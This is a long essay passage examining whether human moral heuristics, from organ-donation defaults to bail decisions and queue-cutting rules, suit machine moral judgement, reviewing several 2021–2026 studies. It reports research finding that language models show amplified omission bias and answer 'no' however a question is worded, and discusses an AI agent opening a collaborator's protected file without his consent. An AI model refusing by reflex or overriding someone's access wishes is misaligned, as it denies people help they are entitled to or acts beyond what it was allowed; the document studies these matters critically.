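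These are good reasons to doubt that people should *decide* by maximising. But both depend on comparing results, which requires a standard. The standard is money for investments, and it might be happiness for moral decisions. Utilitarians hold that the right action is the one that produces the most happiness, but they can agree that people produce more of it by following simple rules than by calculating. John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick thought that ordinary morality worked roughly like this. So Gigerenzer's arguments don't rule out maximising as a standard for judging decisions, and they don't provide an alternative.

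### Sunstein's misfiring rules of thumb

In *Fast, Frugal, and (Sometimes) Wrong* (2008), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein replied to Gigerenzer that heuristics operate in morality and lead to moral errors. He believes that many strong moral intuitions come from rules that work well in familiar cases but that people also apply where the reasons for the rules are absent.

*On dual processing and heuristic approaches to moral cognition* (2008) argues that Gigerenzer's and Sunstein's accounts differ in important ways and should be kept apart. One difference is that Gigerenzer's rules, such as copying one's peers, have no moral content, and a programmer could write most of them down. Sunstein's are moral rules, such as "do not tamper with nature" or "do not let people pay to do wrong", and are much less precise. It is hard to say in advance which cases count as tampering, so a researcher could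 invoke the rule after the fact to explain almost any objection to a new technology.

His most convincing example concerns betrayal. Koehler and Gershoff asked people to choose between two equally priced cars. In a serious accident, drivers of the first car had a 2 per cent chance of dying from the impact. Drivers of the second had a 1 per cent chance of dying from the impact and a further 0.01 per cent chance of being killed by the airbag. Out of 10,000 drivers in such accidents, 200 would die in the first car and 101 in the second. Over two thirds of people chose the first car, although people had no trouble choosing the lower risk when the airbag wasn't involved.

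Sunstein suggests that they were applying a rule against rewarding betrayals of trust, which makes sense for a babysitter who steals but not for an airbag. Koehler and Gershoff defended the choice, arguing that a safety device that kills can damage trust in manufacturers and governments. Sunstein answered that it does so only because people are so averse to betrayal, so the aversion can't justify itself. His diagnosis is persuasive because nearly everyone who buys an airbag wants to survive a crash, which makes the choice an error by the buyer's own standard.

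Many people think that a doctor may, at a patient's request, withdraw life-sustaining equipment but not give a lethal injection. Sunstein thinks they are stretching a sensible rule, that harmful acts are usually worse than harmful omissions, to a case where the difference doesn't matter. But a person who believes that doctors must never kill cares about the difference between killing and letting die in itself, so she isn't using her belief as a shortcut to something else.

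In her commentary on Sunstein's theory, the legal scholar Barbara Fried argues that a heuristic is a means to an end. In factual judgements the end is clearly a correct estimate, but in moral ones someone first has to decide whether an intuition is a means to some further principle or a principle in its own right. Her example is a small child who falls down a well. Society spends millions on the rescue and puts the rescuers in danger, while the same citizens would refuse to spend a tenth as much on safety measures that would save 100 lives. If the only aim is to save lives, the rescue is a terrible mistake. But people may also think it wrong to stand by while a child they can see is dying, and Fried asks why this shouldn't count as a principle.

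Sunstein hopes to avoid such disputes by relying on what he calls weak consequentialism, the view that the consequences of laws matter, other things being equal. He considers this modest enough for almost anyone to accept. The legal scholar Matthew Adler found it ambiguous. If consequences matter only a little, a person can accept the view and still reject lethal injections without making a mistake. If they matter enough to outweigh her objection, the view is no longer modest enough for almost anyone to accept.

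### Errors by a person's own standard

In his philosophy dissertation, *Subjective Moral Biases & Fallacies*, Herman (2019) calls Sunstein's treatment groundbreaking but highly problematic. He argues that calling a moral judgement an error seems to require an appeal to moral truth, which science can't supply. He proposes instead to measure each person's judgements against an idealised version of that person's own morality. A judge who sincerely opposes racism but unknowingly gives Black defendants longer sentences would be making an error, whatever the moral truth is.

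This gives researchers something to study, and it explains why the airbag example works. It also gives people a reason to accept correction, since they already regard the standard as binding. But by this standard, a judge who believes in racial discrimination makes no error when he discriminates. He would err only if he treated defendants fairly by accident. A tool built to make each judge follow his own morality would make this one more consistently racist, so a designer who adopted the standard would still have to choose whose morality to use.

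Consistency is another check that doesn't require moral truth. In a well-known problem by Tversky and Kahneman, a disease will kill 600 people unless the government acts. Most people prefer a programme that will certainly save 200 of them to one with a one-third chance of saving everybody and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. When the same two programmes are described by how many people will die, most people prefer the gamble. A person who makes both choices has ranked the same outcomes in opposite ways, and she must give up at least one of her answers unless something other than the outcomes explains the difference.

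This tests coherence, the kind of standard that the Berlin group prefers to replace with accuracy about the world. Moral judgements can't be checked for accuracy without a criterion, so coherence may be the least controversial test left. But it is a weak test, because someone who always chooses the certain option and someone who always gambles would both pass.

### Organ donation and the default rule

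Organ donation is Gigerenzer's main example of a simple rule with moral consequences. An estimated 5,000 Americans and 1,000 Germans were dying each year while waiting for an organ. Some countries have opt-in laws, under which nobody is a donor without signing up, and others have opt-out laws, under which everybody is a donor unless they object. He cites figures that Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein published in 2003. About 4 per cent of Danes and 12 per cent of Germans were potential donors under opt-in laws, compared with about 86 per cent of people in Sweden and 99.9 per cent in France and Austria under opt-out laws.

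National character is unlikely to explain such a large gap between neighbours. Ignorance is also an unlikely explanation, because the Netherlands, another opt-in country, sent 12 million letters about donation to a population of 16 million, with practically no effect. Gigerenzer concludes that most people in all these countries follow the same rule of doing nothing if there is a default, which leads to opposite behaviour where the laws set different defaults.

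These figures count everyone whose status matched the default, including people who were not following the rule, such as a Frenchwoman who wants to donate and does nothing because she knows the law already makes her a donor. Johnson and Goldstein's online experiment gives a better estimate. They asked Americans to imagine that they had moved to a new state and could effortlessly confirm or change their donor status. Just over 80 per cent ended up as donors when donation was the default, and about half as many when it was not. If the default pushed nobody in the opposite direction, roughly 40 in 100 people would donate under either law, nearly 20 would refuse under either, and 40 would accept either default. The rule therefore describes a large minority in this experiment, though Gigerenzer notes that defaults have a stronger influence in real life.

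Whether the rule works well depends on the goal. If the goal is to have more potential donors, it works well under opt-out laws and badly under opt-in laws. If the goal is to save lives, counting potential donors isn't enough, because a donor has to die in circumstances that leave the organs usable, and a hospital has to be able to remove them in time. Abadie and Gay (2006), whose work Gigerenzer cites, estimated that actual donation rates were 25 to 30 per cent higher on average in opt-out countries, after allowing for other influences such as the number of fatal road accidents. An opt-in country with 1,000 donors a year might then have 1,250 to 1,300 under an opt-out law. That would save many lives, but the increase is much smaller than the eightfold difference in potential donors between Germany and Austria. A comparison between countries also can't rule out the effects of every other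 difference between them.

A third possible goal is to match people's donor status to their wishes. In a European survey, 69 per cent of Danes said they would be willing to donate, so at least 65 in 100 were willing but not registered. In Sweden, 81 per cent said they were willing and about 86 per cent were potential donors, so at least 5 in 100 were potential donors who had not said they were willing. By this measure, the default rule served Swedes much better than Danes.

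But the two kinds of mismatch may not be equally bad. Suppose that all Danes kept the default and that the 31 per cent who didn't say yes were all opposed. An opt-in law would then go against the wishes of 69 people in 100, and an opt-out law against the wishes of 31. The opt-out law would still be worse if taking an organ from an objector were more than about 2.2 times (69/31) as bad as failing to take one from a willing donor, but the survey can't establish whether it is.

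Gigerenzer says that changing a default isn't paternalistic as long as it helps people reach their own goals and doesn't force them. But his evidence shows that defaults can work against what people say they want. When the German town of Schönau made green electricity the default, almost all its citizens kept it, although nearly half had strongly opposed its introduction. Some of these opponents may have changed their minds, but if the others simply did nothing, the rule of sticking with the default led them to support a policy they had opposed.

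### Magistrates and bail

Bail decisions are a case in which experts supply the right answers. In 2003, the psychologist Mandeep Dhami studied how British magistrates decide whether to release defendants before trial. Gigerenzer reports that the magistrates appear to use a fast-and-frugal tree.

Suppose a decision tree predicts a court's bail decisions by asking only whether the prosecution opposes bail. If the answer is yes, it predicts detention, and if it is no, release. Out of 100 defendants, the prosecution opposes bail for 30. The magistrates detain 27 of these and 3 of the other 70, so the tree matches their decisions for 27 + 67 = 94 defendants.

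We can also score the same tree by whether defendants would return to court if released. Suppose that 9 of the 30 would fail to return, and 6 of the other 70. The tree is then correct for 9 + 64 = 73 defendants, while a rule that released everyone would be correct for 85. The court may still have reason not to release everyone, since a defendant's disappearance may do more harm than an unnecessary night in jail. But the tree's accuracy in predicting magistrates' decisions is no guide to its accuracy in predicting whether defendants will return, which is what the statistical bail rules are meant to predict.

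Legality is a third standard, which neither count measures. If the law requires magistrates to consider each defendant's circumstances for themselves, a tree that only repeats the prosecution's request always fails this requirement, even when a careful court would have reached the same decision. A machine that copied the tree would predict magistrates' decisions accurately and be very easy to explain. But a defendant who asked why he was in jail would learn that the prosecution had requested it, and he could fairly object that the court's job was to check whether the prosecution was right.

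The tree might still be useful as a criticism of the court. If magistrates say they weigh all the evidence, but one question predicts 94 per cent of their decisions, someone should check whether they do. Perhaps the prosecution looks at the same evidence and usually reaches the same conclusion. Researchers could test this with cases in which the prosecution's request and the other evidence point in opposite directions.

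### When people agree on the goal

The fifth premise is easiest to defend where people agree on what a decision is for. We can then recommend a heuristic because it reaches that goal more often than the alternatives do. Gigerenzer gets from facts to advice in this way. Doctors interpret test results better when they see simple counts of patients instead of conditional probabilities, so they ought to use counts if they want to interpret the results correctly.

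When people agree on a goal, they can even find that a well-meant rule fails to achieve it. Many parents want all their children to receive the same total attention over their childhoods, so they divide their attention equally each day. Gigerenzer cites research by Ralph Hertwig and colleagues, who found that this works for two children but not for three. Suppose three children are born three years apart and each leaves home at 18. The eldest has the parents to herself for three years, shares them with one sibling for three years, and shares them with two siblings for twelve. She receives the equivalent of 3 + 1.5 + 4 = 8.5 years of undivided attention. So does the youngest, who has the parents to himself for the last three years. The middle child never has them alone and receives 1.5 + 4 + 1.5 = 7 years.

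The calculation needs no moral theory, because the parents have already said what they want. But it doesn't show whether they are right to want it. If one child is seriously ill, they may decide that equal time was the wrong goal.

People can also agree on a bad goal. Gigerenzer's examples of experts whose choices follow take-the-best include professional burglars choosing which houses to rob. Take-the-best may serve a burglar very well, and a gang of burglars may agree completely on its goal.

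People who share a goal often disagree about its limits and about which mistakes are worse. Doctors using the heart attack tree, for example, may disagree about how to weigh missed cases against false alarms. Nearly everyone wants fewer people to die waiting for an organ, but people disagree about whether silence counts as consent to donate. People can use evidence about heuristics to learn what each choice would lead to, but they still have to make the choice themselves, which can be easy to forget when a rule has a long record of accuracy.

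The fifth premise is therefore true only where people have settled the goal, its limits and how much worse some mistakes are than others. In those cases, a simple rule can be as good at judging what ought to be done as it is at predicting facts. In other cases, human heuristics are evidence only of how people judge. A designer who copies them will also copy the obedience of Milgram's participants, unless something other than the heuristics gives a reason to leave it out.

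## Machine moral judgement built on human shortcuts

People usually follow moral rules, but they recognise cases in which breaking a rule is fine. A machine that copied only the rules would get those cases wrong, so some researchers have studied how people decide on exceptions. Others have proposed a standard for judging when a moral rule has failed. The Berlin group has such a standard only for questions of fact.

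### Exceptions to the rule against cutting in line

Nearly everyone accepts that a deli should serve customers in the order they arrive, but a customer who drops his spoon can usually ask for another without queuing again. *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* describes a study of 25 such cases, set at a deli, an airport security check and a bathroom. The researchers recruited 407 people online and kept the answers of the 301 who passed an attention check. Each participant read cases from one of the three places and answered yes or no to whether cutting in line was acceptable. They also rated how much better or worse off the cutter and the people in line would be, on a scale from −50 to +50, and what would happen if everyone in the same situation cut in line.

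The researchers call this last test universalisation. Serving a soda may hold up the line no longer than serving a glass of tap water. But if everyone who wanted to buy something could go straight to the counter, there would be no line, whereas free refills would delay the others by only a few seconds each. Participants' universalisation ratings correlated more strongly with their verdicts than any of their other ratings did. The benefit to the cutter had no detectable influence.

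Approval of cutting in line varied gradually from case to case, so the researchers infer that people weren't using a simple rule. If everyone had allowed cutting only by people who didn't want the line's main service, such as food, the cases would have split into two clear groups. But gradual variation can also arise when different people use different simple rules. For example, if 40 per cent of people never allow cutting and 60 per cent allow it for any quick request, the man with the spoon gets 60 per cent approval.

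To represent these judgements in a machine, the researchers extended an existing tool, the conditional preference network, which stores preferences that depend on circumstances, such as preferring red wine to white with meat. In one of their examples, John never lets anyone ahead of him in line at the airport. Elsewhere, he lets people ahead if he is on time and refuses if he is late.

The extended network has three layers. The first holds two facts, the place and the reason for cutting in line. The second holds ratings, such as how much worse off the last person in line would be, and the third holds the verdict. The links from the ratings to the verdict represent slow, deliberate thinking. A direct link from the place to the verdict represents applying a rule without further thought. The researchers added this link because participants judged cutting at the airport differently from cutting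 at the deli or the bathroom.

The 2024 version of *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* reports that its network predicted people's verdicts better than most standard machine-learning methods, which is a good result for a model whose structure people can read. However, the participants supplied the ratings, and a machine in a real deli would have to estimate them. The links in the network are also less certain than they look in a diagram. The researchers compared every pair of cases on seven ratings, in 2,100 tests. With a 5 per cent threshold, about 105 of these would look significant by chance even if none of the cases differed.

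A more basic limit is that the network predicts only what people will accept, so it has no standard for judging when the majority is wrong.

### Agreement as a standard for rules

Sydney Levine, one of the researchers on the queue study, has since co-written a proposal that includes such a standard. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) adds resource rationality to contractualism, a family of views in moral philosophy that hold people should act as they would agree to act under fair conditions.

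Their ideal is the agreement that everyone affected would reach if they were rational and had perfect information and unlimited time. One way to make this precise comes from the mathematician John Nash. For each arrangement *x*, work out how much each person *i* would gain compared with having no agreement, Δ*u*ᵢ(*x*), and multiply the gains together:

Δ*u*₁(*x*) × Δ*u*₂(*x*) × … × Δ*u*ₙ(*x*).

The best arrangement is the one with the largest product of the people's gains. If two people can choose between a plan that gives each a gain of 4 and a plan that gives them gains of 9 and 1, the products are 16 and 9, so the equal plan wins although its total gain is smaller.

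Nobody can work this out for every decision, so Levine and colleagues describe a toolbox of approximations. The most expensive is to bring people together to negotiate, as citizens' assemblies do. A machine can save effort by simulating the negotiation, which they call virtual bargaining, or by asking what would happen if everyone acted in the same way. Cheapest of all is to apply a stored rule that earlier agreements have produced. The machine chooses among these methods much as Lieder and Griffiths think people choose strategies, by picking the method *m* with the highest expected value of

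(product of gains from the arrangement that *m* selects) − (cost of using *m*).

Suppose the best arrangement is worth 16 units (the numbers here are invented). Simulated bargaining always finds it but uses computation worth 5 units. A stored rule uses computation worth 1 unit and finds the best arrangement in ordinary cases, but in unusual cases it leads to an arrangement worth only 4. If the probability that the case is unusual is *q*, the rule's expected net value is 16 − 12*q* − 1, and bargaining's is 16 − 5 = 11. Bargaining is better if *q* is above 1/3. If the arrangements are worth ten times as much and the computation is unchanged, bargaining is better when *q* is above 1/30. So the machine should reason harder when a case seems unusual or when more is at stake.

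Subtracting a penalty for thinking from a product of gains creates a technical problem, because the result depends on the units. Measuring one person's gains in units half the size doubles every product. This doesn't change which arrangement is best, but in the example it lowers the threshold for bargaining from 1/3 to 1/6. Someone therefore has to decide how to measure each person's gains before the machine can calculate how long to think.

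The proposal's main advantage over a bare heuristic is that it allows for cases where a rule gives the wrong answer. Levine and colleagues imagine a town that forbids noise after 10 pm. On New Year's Eve, someone holds a late party, and all the neighbours within earshot have been invited and have agreed to it. A machine with only the rule would stop the party, but one that treats the rule as a quick substitute for the neighbours' agreement has a reason to make an exception, because it has information about what they agreed to.

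This partly solves the problem of the missing criterion, but only for people who accept contractualism. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that other ideals are possible and would welcome similar work on them. A utilitarian, for example, would judge the same rule by the total well-being it produces, and might prefer the plan with gains of 9 and 1.

### Testing the proposal on language models

Levine and colleagues wrote 240 cases that an AI agent might face, such as whether to open a research collaborator's protected file when nobody can reach him to ask. In the 120 hard cases, breaking a common rule would benefit everyone involved. In the 120 easy ones, following the rule and simulating a negotiation led to the same answer. They gave the cases to four language models with four kinds of prompt, and measured effort by how much text the models produced.

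| Prompt | Easy cases | Hard cases | Amount of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simply give a judgement | nearly perfect | reasonably accurate | very little |
| Find the relevant rule and apply it | nearly perfect | low accuracy | little |
| Simulate a negotiation | nearly perfect | nearly perfect | most |
| First choose between rule and negotiation | nearly perfect | high accuracy | in between |

The last prompt told the model to consider how unusual the case was and how much was at stake. It seemed to help most with o4-mini, the smallest of the four models.

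The accuracy figures depend heavily on how the researchers set up the test. They labelled the right answers themselves, based on what an ideal negotiation would produce, so a model that simulates a negotiation is following the procedure that produced the labels. Its high score shows that models can carry out this procedure, but doesn't show that the procedure gives morally right answers.

A much simpler method might also have done well. In the cases the researchers used to develop their prompts, breaking the rule benefited everyone in the hard cases and only the rule-breaker in the easy ones. If the 240 agent cases follow the same pattern, a fast-and-frugal tree with a single question, whether everyone affected gains, could separate the hard cases from the easy ones. A harder test would include cases in which breaking the rule seems to benefit everyone, but the machine lacks information about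 one person's good reason to object.

Such cases matter because imagined agreement isn't consent. The collaborator whose file the agent opens hasn't agreed to this, and he may keep the file locked for reasons he has told nobody. If the agent can wait until he answers his phone, asking him is safer and more faithful to the contractualist ideal.

### Regret and ranked norms

Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, also measure moral shortcuts against an ideal, but their ideal is an agent with unlimited computing power. The agent considers everyone affected and follows the consequences of each action indefinitely. A shortcut's regret is how much worse its result is than the ideal agent's.

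A limited agent has to economise on breadth, which is how many people and relationships it distinguishes, or on depth, which is how many steps ahead it looks. In their simplest cost model, breadth *b* and depth *H* must satisfy

α*b* + β*bH*ᵖ ≤ *B*,

where *B* is the budget and α, β and *p* are constants. If all three constants are 1 and the budget is 120, an agent with a breadth of 10 can look 11 steps ahead. If it doubles its breadth to 20, it can look only 5 steps ahead.

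Kanwal and colleagues illustrate this with an online network of two extremists, two moderates and one person who connects them. A moderator can punish only the extremists, or the extremists and the connector. Punishing the connector stops extreme views from spreading right away, but it also causes resentment that slowly reaches everyone. The table shows the total value of each policy, where higher (less negative) values are better.

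| Steps considered | Punish the extremists only | Punish the connector too |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| 10 | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| no limit | −0.634 | −0.955 |

A moderator who looks two steps ahead punishes the connector and incurs a regret of about 0.32, while one who looks ten steps ahead makes the better choice. Too little breadth can cause the same mistake. If the moderator's software puts the connector in the same category as the extremists, it has to treat all three alike, however far ahead it looks.

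Kanwal and colleagues chose the parameters behind these numbers for illustration, so the numbers show only that such reversals can happen. They also assume that the machine already has correct information about what is good for everyone. They say that they don't favour any ethical theory, but they define the ideal result as a sum of welfare over time. Like Sunstein, they therefore treat the belief that doctors must never kill as a shortcut rather than a principle. They also treat contractualism as a shortcut, whereas Levine and colleagues treat it as the ideal that shortcuts approximate.

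In *MoralityGym*, Rosen, Singh and colleagues (2026) leave the choice of standard to the designer, who ranks the norms that an agent should follow. They built 98 small simulated worlds based on the trolley problem, in which the agent can save some people by harming others. In one, a trolley will kill five people unless the agent acts. The agent can flip a switch, which sends the trolley towards three others, or push a bystander onto the track, which kills him and saves the five.

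Each norm gets a score between 0 and 1, and the overall score is a weighted average. With two norms, the weights are 200 for the higher and 1 for the lower, so the higher norm almost always decides. These are noncompensatory weights, like those under which take-the-best agrees with a linear model. Applying the formula to the three actions gives these results:

| Action | Deaths | Score if "never harm someone personally" ranks first | Score if "minimise deaths" ranks first |
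|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Flip the switch | 3 | 0.997 | 0.403 |
| Push the bystander | 1 | 0.004 | 0.796 |

Swapping the two norms changes the best action from flipping the switch to pushing the bystander. The benchmark measures how well an agent follows a ranking, so a designer who chose the wrong ranking could still train an agent that scored well. The weights also penalise small risks heavily. Under the first ranking, an agent with a 1 per cent chance of pushing the bystander loses 2 points before averaging, while it can gain at most 1 point by preventing deaths. Rosen and colleagues report that standard methods for training safe agents showed important limitations on the benchmark.

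### An illustration: three questions at a deli counter

The following rule is invented to compare these proposals. A machine at a deli decides whether someone may go ahead of the line by asking up to three questions:

1. Does the person urgently need something for their health? If so, let them go ahead.
2. Otherwise, do they want to buy something? If so, they wait.
3. Otherwise, will their request take more than a minute? If so, they wait. If not, let them go ahead.

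A customer asks for a new spoon. The machine lets him go ahead and prints: "No urgent health need, not buying anything, takes under a minute." Another customer wants a soda. The machine makes her wait and prints: "No urgent health need, buying something." Both explanations are complete and accurate, and most people would probably agree with both decisions.

A technician then arrives to repair the oven, as in one of the cases from the queue study. He needs to question the cashier for three minutes and then spend ten minutes on the repair. Five customers are waiting to order hot sandwiches, and each order takes two minutes. The machine makes him wait and prints "No urgent health need, not buying anything, takes more than a minute." This explanation is also accurate, but the decision makes everyone worse off. If the technician goes first, the cashier can take the orders during the repair, and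 both are finished after 13 minutes. If he goes last, the oven starts working after 23 minutes, so all five customers eat ten minutes later.

The preference network from the queue study would factor in that everyone in line benefits and that things would go well if every technician in this situation went ahead. It would probably predict that people approve, but it would do so because they approve, whatever their reasons.

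A machine built on resource-rational contractualism could simulate a negotiation and find that all five customers would let him through. It could also ask them, since they are standing there. It could then store a new exception for people whose work speeds up the line. But first it has to detect that the case is unusual. A man who wants to ask some questions at a deli may seem so ordinary that the machine applies the old rule without considering the oven.

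In the terms of *Bounded Morality*, the rule lacks depth, because a machine that evaluates only the next few minutes counts the delay but not the working oven. The rule also lacks breadth, because it puts the technician in the same category as a customer with many questions about next week's catering order. The regret is 5 × 10 = 50 minutes of waiting.

When a machine follows ranked norms, its decisions depend on how the designer ranks them. If "follow the three-question rule" ranks above "keep total waiting time low", the machine must send the technician to the back. Reversing the order lets him go ahead, but it also lets the customer who wants a soda cut in front of everyone, which most people would find unfair. If a soda takes 30 seconds, serving her first makes the five others wait a combined 2.5 minutes longer but saves her ten minutes, so total waiting time falls.

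The exception also makes the decision harder to explain, because the printed rule no longer accounts for it. The machine has to report the negotiation it simulated and the interests it attributed to each customer. If a language model ran the simulation, its report may be no more reliable than any other chain of thought. A designer can recover some of the lost simplicity by adding the exception to the printed rule, but only after someone has checked that it works in other cases.

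### Moral biases of language models

Language models already give moral advice, though no one has written them a rule or specified an ideal. *When to Make Exceptions* (2022) compared early models with people on queue-jumping and similar cases. In the study, 403 people judged requests to cut in line in four places, including a classroom. The requests varied in how long the cutter would delay the line, how badly off he would be if he had to wait, and whether cutting went against the line's purpose.

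Sarah Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Resource-Rational Moral Judgment*, tested whether people and language models reason harder as the stakes rise. In two dilemmas, people relied less on a general rule and more on effortful reasoning when more was at stake, but the results for language models were mixed. Levine and colleagues' later experiment doesn't show whether newer models adjust their reasoning to the stakes unprompted, because they were instructed in the prompt to choose their method that way.

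Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder found more worrying biases. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025), they compared several models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. When a dilemma set self-interest against the common good, the models were more altruistic than people. When it set a moral rule against better consequences, the models showed a stronger omission bias (a preference for doing nothing over acting) than people did.

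A second experiment, with 474 people, confirmed this and found that most of the models, unlike the people, also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded. A model with this bias might answer "no" both when asked whether to let the technician go ahead and when asked whether to make him wait. These answers contradict each other, so at least one is wrong on any moral theory. A third experiment, with 491 people, found the same biases in everyday dilemmas taken from Reddit.

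Omission bias is harder to assess because a preference for doing nothing may reflect a principle rather than an error. But if a model's advice favours inaction more strongly than the people asking for it do, the model isn't reproducing their heuristic accurately, whether or not the heuristic is good.

Cheung and colleagues compared versions of models and traced the biases to the training that turns a language model into a chatbot. Companies may use this training to make models cautious, and "no" is often the cautious answer. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may have different biases.

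### Learning moral intuitions directly

All these proposals use either a rule or a theory of what makes a rule good. A designer could instead train a machine on people's judgements of many cases and let it judge new cases by their similarity to the old ones. Liwei Jiang and colleagues did this in 2021 with Delphi, a neural network trained on people's judgements of everyday situations. Levine and colleagues point out that common ways of training language models work partly like this, because they present cases with approved answers.

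This approach has a serious argument in its favour. People can see that the technician should go ahead even if they can't state the rule they are using, and any short rule they wrote down would probably fail in some other case. Moral theories also depend on intuitions. Many philosophers reject the theory that we should always minimise deaths partly because it would require us to push the bystander, which seems wrong to them. If intuitions are good enough to refute a theory, a defender of this approach may ask why a machine should follow a theory instead of the intuitions.

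One objection to training a machine on human judgements is that it will learn the biases of the people who supplied them. *Computational ethics*, by Awad, Levine and colleagues, discusses doctors who have to ration beds and ventilators in an epidemic. An algorithm trained on their past decisions might reveal considerations that are missing from official policy. Ethicists and doctors, with advice from the public, would have to decide whether these were sound or were "ethically unfounded biases and heuristics". Kanwal and colleagues add that people's judgements reflect the limits of human attention and memory, so a machine that imitates them may reproduce the effects of limits it doesn't have.

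A consideration can also seem fair in each case yet have unfair results overall. In another of Awad and colleagues' examples, an algorithm that allocates kidneys gives priority to patients in better general health. Many people would find this reasonable when comparing two patients. But poverty makes people more likely to have other illnesses, so the algorithm puts poor patients at a disadvantage. Someone who judges pairs of patients one at a time may never notice this.

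A defender can reply that the designer could select the intuitions more carefully, using only judgements that people make calmly, with full information and nothing to gain, and surveying people from many countries. This would remove some biases. But if the designer excludes a judgement because it reflects prejudice against the poor, she is relying on a principle about prejudice and not just on the survey.

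Awad and colleagues accept this and recommend working in both directions, which philosophers call reflective equilibrium. The designer states a principle that fits people's considered judgements, tests it on further cases, and revises the principle or the judgements. In the kidney example, she might keep the principle that health matters but stop counting illnesses that poverty makes more common. Someone who lost a place in the queue because of this change could then ask for the principle and argue against it. If the designer had trained the machine on judgements alone, he could only find out which earlier cases resembled his.

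## Where the comparison between people and machines fails

The sixth premise is that the conditions that make heuristics good for people also hold for machines. There are at least five reasons to doubt this, some much stronger than others.

### Different limits

In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, Griffiths (2020) traces much of human thinking to three limits. A person has less than a million hours of experience to learn from, one brain of fixed power, and no way to copy its contents into another brain. Machines need not share any of these limits. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, learned from over 400 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words. Someone speaking at 150 words a minute would need about 5,000 years to say that much. Engineers can also add processors and copy what one machine has learned to others.

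People and machines have different limits, so they need different shortcuts. The fastest human solvers of the Rubik's cube use methods that take around 50 moves but fit in a short booklet. A computer with a huge table of shortest solutions never needs more than 20. People can memorize the methods in the booklet, but a machine with room for the table would need more moves if it copied them.

The same applies to take-the-best. In the earlier example with 10p for a correct answer, it beat a weighted sum only because it took a person less effort. A computer that already has the cues can run either rule for a tiny fraction of a penny, so the weighted sum, which is right slightly more often, comes out ahead with about 7.5p against 7.1p. But if each cue is a medical test that costs £50, a rule that stops early saves money whether a doctor or a machine applies it. The benefit of using less information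 can therefore carry over to machines even where the benefit of saving mental effort does not.

Computer scientists can judge a machine by a standard called bounded optimality. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023) explain in *(Ir)rationality in AI* that an agent meets this standard if no other agent with the same computing resources would do better on average. The best program for a phone may therefore differ from the best one for a data centre, and neither has to resemble a person. They add that the standard is often hard to meet in practice.

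Reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer, are limited in their own way by money, time and the amount of text they can process at once. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) reports that, with reasoning switched on for mechanics problems, one model produced 21 times as many tokens and some took more than ten times as long. Three models improved by 5 to 9 per cent, but some others did worse.

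A language model that reasons in writing saves little computation by skipping cues. A table of ten facts about two schools adds perhaps a hundred tokens to the question, while the reasoning can run to thousands. Stopping the reasoning early is a more useful shortcut. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested this on problems about what other people believe, and found that cutting the reasoning off at a suitable length gave better results than letting the model decide when to stop. On one test, the best limit was 1,000 tokens for a small Qwen model and 2,000 for a larger one. On an easier test, the larger model also did best with 1,000. A designer therefore has to fit the stopping rule to both the model and the task, and can't work out what suits the model from rules that suit people.

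A defender of the premise can reply that people and machines seem to find the same problems hard. In *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025), de Varda and colleagues compared the length of models' reasoning with the time people took on seven kinds of task, and found correlations between 0.34 and 0.89. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) reports a similar match for choosing the best explanation, after controlling for question length.

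Other results are less favourable. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) found no general match between models and people on tasks with invented words. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) found that changing two models' reasoning budgets did not change how closely their effort matched people's. Models' effort also seems to grow faster than people's. *Think Fast* (2026) estimates that a problem that takes people ten times as long requires about 15 times as many reasoning tokens. If that ratio holds, one that takes people 100 times as long requires about 225 times as many.

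Even a close match between people and models would not show that they use the same rules. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* points out that each may have adapted to the tasks in its own way. The evidence supports building machines that spend more effort on harder problems, which they can do without using any human heuristic.

The comparison does hold where a machine faces the same constraint as a person. Griffiths gives the example of software that has to adapt to a new user after seeing very little of her behaviour. With so little data, a simple rule's low variance helps the software as much as it would help a person.

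### One rule in many copies

People who use the same heuristic still make different mistakes, partly because they know different things. Someone who uses the recognition heuristic and has heard of Heidelberg but not Wuppertal will wrongly guess that Heidelberg is larger, while someone who knows different cities will be wrong about another pair. Copies of one program with the same information all make the same mistakes.

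Suppose three employers each wrongly reject 10 per cent of good applicants. If their mistakes are independent, a good applicant has a 0.1 per cent chance of being turned away by all three. If they share one rule, 10 per cent of good applicants are turned away by all three, even though the average number of wrong rejections is the same.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that firms that share a rule can also end up worse off, even if the rule is more accurate than their own judgement. In the paper's model, two firms hire one candidate each from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own human evaluator or an algorithm that its rival can also use. The firms then choose in a random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available.

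In an example with invented numbers, one candidate is outstanding and the others are equally ordinary. An evaluator spots her 60 per cent of the time and otherwise ranks her too low for anyone to hire. The algorithm spots her 80 per cent of the time. If both firms rank her first, the firm that chooses first gets her.

| Firm X uses | Firm Y uses | X hires her | Y hires her | Neither does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
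| own evaluator | own evaluator | 42% | 42% | 16% |
| algorithm | own evaluator | 56% | 36% | 8% |
| algorithm | algorithm | 40% | 40% | 20% |

Firm X is more likely to hire the candidate if it uses the algorithm, whether firm Y uses its own evaluator (56 per cent against 42) or the algorithm (40 per cent against 36). The same is true for Y, so both firms adopt the algorithm, and each ends up with a 40 per cent chance of hiring her instead of 42. Two independent evaluators would both miss her 16 per cent of the time (0.4 × 0.4), whereas two firms using the same algorithm both miss her 20 per cent of the time.

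Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two conditions, however accurate human evaluators are, there is a more accurate algorithm that two hiring firms would both adopt even though doing so leaves them jointly worse off. The first condition is that when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the first choice on either ranking is still better on average than the second choice. The second is that the firm that hires second does better if the firm before it used a less accurate ranking.

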